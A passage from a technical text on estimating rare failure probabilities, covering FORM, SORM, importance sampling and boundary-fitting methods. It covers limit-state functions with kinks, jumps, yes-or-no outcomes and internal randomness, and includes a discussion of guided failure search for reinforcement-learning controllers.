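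Reversing the wedge gives a system that fails when u₁ + |u₂| ≥ 3. It has two design points, (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), each at a distance of 2.12. FORM at either one gives 0.017, and SORM gives the same because both faces are flat. The true probability is 2 × 0.017 − 0.00029 = 0.034. A search that starts at the origin and estimates the gradient symmetrically stops at the kink at (3, 0) and gives a probability 25 times too low. Importance sampling centred on both design points recovers the correct value with about 250 samples, but would need about 135,000 if centred on only one, compared with 2,900 for plain Monte Carlo.

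Many slight kinks can together act like a curve. For example, a small ReLU network can exactly represent a safe set shaped like a regular twelve-sided polygon whose sides are each at distance 3 from the origin. The failure probability is 0.0100, but FORM and SORM at one design point both give 0.00135, because every side has zero curvature and the boundary bends only at the corners.

SORM can fail in the same way on a smooth boundary if the curvature is zero at the design point. Vořechovský gives the example g = 3 − u₁⁴/33 − u₂, whose design point is (0, 3). SORM gives the same estimate as FORM here, but the boundary passes almost as close to the origin near (2.84, 1.02) and (−2.84, 1.02), and the true probability is about 0.0046, more than three times that estimate.

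Kinks in the limit-state function away from the failure boundary do not change the failure probability, but they can misdirect the search for the design point. Gerasimov and Vořechovský repeat Breitung's example with design points at (4, 0) and (0, 5), in which a gradient search from around the origin finds only the farther one. The result depends on the starting point and the algorithm. HL-RF reaches the nearer point in two steps from the origin itself, but from (0, 1.5) it goes to the farther one, where FORM underestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 110.

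### Jumps

When g jumps at the boundary, its gradient on either side does not indicate where the boundary is. Suppose that G falls linearly from 1.03 at the origin to 1.00 at u₁ = 3, then drops to −1 and continues falling at the same rate. HL-RF extrapolates this slope and steps to u₁ = 103, then to −97, and alternates between these two points indefinitely.

Vořechovský studied a shallow two-bar timber truss that spans 10 metres. Under a sudden load, the top joint either stays about 1 metre above the supports or snaps through to about 1 metre below them. The load and the initial bend of one bar are random, and g is the final height of the joint. The true failure probability is 0.0000256.

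A FORM search that used no derivatives stopped after 122 simulations at a distance of 4.38, which gives 0.0000059, less than a quarter of the true value. The jump explains only part of this error. The boundary roughly follows a quarter of a circle of radius 4.26, and even at the correct distance FORM would give only 0.000010. (A quarter of the probability outside such a circle is 0.000029, close to the truth.)

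Fitting a smooth function to the computed heights caused much larger errors. The fitted function oscillated strongly around the jump, classified large safe areas as failures, and gave a failure probability of about 0.8.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

If a test returns only success or failure, g is constant on each side of the failure boundary. Its gradient there is zero, so the HL-RF update divides by zero. Subset simulation cannot rank the safe samples to select which to keep, because they all have the same value of g.

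Vořechovský shows the effect on a boundary that winds around a circle, with seven design points 3 from the origin and a failure probability of 0.00258. Given numerical values of g, FORM found one design point in 33 evaluations and returned 0.00135. Because the boundary curves away from the origin at each design point, SORM lowered the estimate to about 0.0010, which is less accurate. Subset simulation was accurate with a few thousand evaluations per stage. None of these methods worked when given only yes-or-no answers.

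His own method needs only those answers. It assumes that every untested point behaves like the nearest tested one. It next evaluates the point expected to settle the classification of the most probability, which may be on the known boundary or in an unexplored region. Importance sampling on the resulting approximation then estimates the failure probability without further simulations. For the winding boundary, the estimate was accurate after about 70 evaluations, and by then the method had found all seven regions. The truss took about 100 evaluations, compared with 5,000 for ordinary importance sampling with a widened density.

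The 2023 extension by Gerasimov and Vořechovský joins the tested points into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. A triangle counts as safe if all its corners are safe, as failed if all have failed, and as mixed otherwise. The total probability inside the mixed triangles and outside the mesh indicates how much is still undecided. In a vehicle suspension problem with three random inputs and a true failure probability of 0.00052, the estimate was 0.00038 after 100 evaluations and 0.00049 after 1,000.

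Both methods can miss a failure region that is surrounded by safe points. On a test function with many small, separate failure regions, Vořechovský's method estimated a failure probability of 0.034 when the true value was 0.073. The extension used every tenth evaluation for a general search, but still needed about 2,500 evaluations to hit the sixteen most central regions. Plain Monte Carlo would have reached a 10 per cent error with about 1,300 evaluations, so refining a boundary saves evaluations only if the boundary is not too extensive.

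The number of inputs sets another limit. For a flat boundary with ten inputs and a failure probability of one in a million, Vořechovský needed about 500 evaluations to find the first failure, compared with an average of a million for random sampling, but the estimates remained erratic afterwards. He sees no simple solution for hundreds of inputs when the output is only a category, and a neural network that reads camera images has far more inputs than that.

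### Randomness inside the system

A controller may choose some of its actions at random, and its surroundings may vary in ways the tester cannot control. The system can then fail on some runs and pass on others from the same starting condition x. A function f(x), the probability of failure from x, replaces the failure boundary.

If the simulator exposes its random numbers, the engineer can treat them as extra inputs, and a boundary exists again in the larger space. But this increases the number of dimensions, since ten random choices per second add 600 inputs to a one-minute drive.

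If the random numbers are hidden, the tester can still choose the starts. With starts drawn from a density q instead of the true density p(x), the second moment of the weighted outcomes is

∫ f(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx,

which is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). When f is always 0 or 1, this is the ideal sampling density from before. Otherwise the square root matters a great deal. Suppose that one start in 1,000 is hard and fails half the time, while the rest fail once in 100,000 runs. The overall failure probability is 0.00051.

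| Starts drawn in proportion to | Share of runs from hard starts | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1% | 196,000 |
| p × f | 98% | 196,000 |
| p × √f | 18% | 5,600 |

Sampling starting points in proportion to their failure probability does not reduce the number of runs needed here, because the rare failures from easy starting points then get very large weights. The best scheme uses four fifths of its runs on easy starting points, although these produce only 2 per cent of the failures.

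Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied this result to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Some controllers drove a simulated car around a track, and others kept a simulated humanoid on its feet. The tester chose the track's shape or the humanoid's initial pose and learned only whether the car crashed or the humanoid fell.

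After 300,000 training runs, a typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 runs. Learning f from its own failures would have taken far more runs than training did. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same controller, already recorded during training. This works as long as the weaker versions tend to fail from the same starts. If they fail a thousand times as often from every start, the predicted f is a thousand times too high, but the sampling density stays the same.

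| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to the first failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to the first failure, guided starts | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, guided starts | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five controllers. The last two rows give the number of runs needed to come within a factor of three of the true probability 95 per cent of the time. For the humanoid, guidance speeds up finding a failure by a factor of more than 3,000, but it speeds up estimating the probability by a factor of only 34, because the estimate has to cover every important kind of failure rather than stop at the first one found.

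The evidence for these two tasks is strong, because Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. It does not show how often, in other systems, weaker versions fail in the same way as the final one. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will direct tests away from the new failures, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain Monte Carlo, which at most doubles the number of runs. This protects against failures common enough for plain sampling to find, but not against the rare ones the method was designed to find.

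### What each remedy gives up

A tester can often replace a yes-or-no outcome with a graded one, such as the smallest gap between two cars instead of whether they collided. This gives the search a slope to follow, but the slope may lead to the wrong place, as it did for Breitung's logistic function. Smoothing a kink makes the SORM result depend on the smoothing width ε, just as it depended on h, because rounding the tip of the wedge over that width gives it a curvature of 1/ε. It is safer to use the graded or smoothed measure only to find the centres, as the jam-end study did with its substitute model, and then to count failures with the original criterion, though a poor measure can still make the search miss a region.

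Fitting a failure boundary reduces the number of simulations needed by assuming the boundary's shape, and the gain is large when the assumption is right. In a test with an oscillator and five inputs, Gerasimov and Vořechovský's triangles gave a failure probability of 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 evaluations, against a true value of 1.57 × 10⁻⁸. A single plane separating the failed points from the safe ones, at a distance of 5.54 from the origin, gives 1.51 × 10⁻⁸ from the same data. The truss example shows the effect of a wrong assumption.

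In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) fit a Gaussian process, which predicts g together with the uncertainty of the prediction, and sample where the model predicts that failure is likely. As a safeguard, they always draw a share of the samples from the original input density. This share is at most 30 per cent in their tests and slowly shrinks. They prove that the sampling density converges to the ideal one if the error of the Gaussian process vanishes, which is doubtful near a jump in g.

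In one test with two inputs, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method found all four within 45 evaluations. The safeguard is very unlikely to explain this, because it supplied on average at most 12 of the 40 new points, and a random point in this test has at most a 1 in 500 chance of failing. A more likely explanation is that the test function is smooth, so the fitted model can estimate its values between the evaluated points. The tests had two to five inputs, and none involved a learned system.

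Gradient-free searches handle kinks and some jumps, but they need more evaluations as the number of inputs grows. They also return one point at a time. If the output is yes or no, they need a failed run before they can start. Bisecting the segment between a failed point and a safe one then locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the segment's length in ten runs, however irregular g is, as long as the segment crosses the boundary only once.

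Sampling more broadly makes the fewest assumptions. Sampling from a normal density centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 3 requires no design-point search and no gradient, but every input that does not affect failure multiplies the second moment by 2.18. For a flat boundary with β = 3, reaching a 10 per cent error takes 4,800 samples with two inputs and 2.5 million with ten, while plain Monte Carlo takes 74,000 in either case.

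With many inputs, adding the original density to the sampling mixture, as for the two-sided component, is a more practical safeguard, but it finds missed regions slowly. If a tenth of the samples come from the original density, a region with a probability of one in 100,000 that the other samples never reach will be sampled on average once in a million runs.
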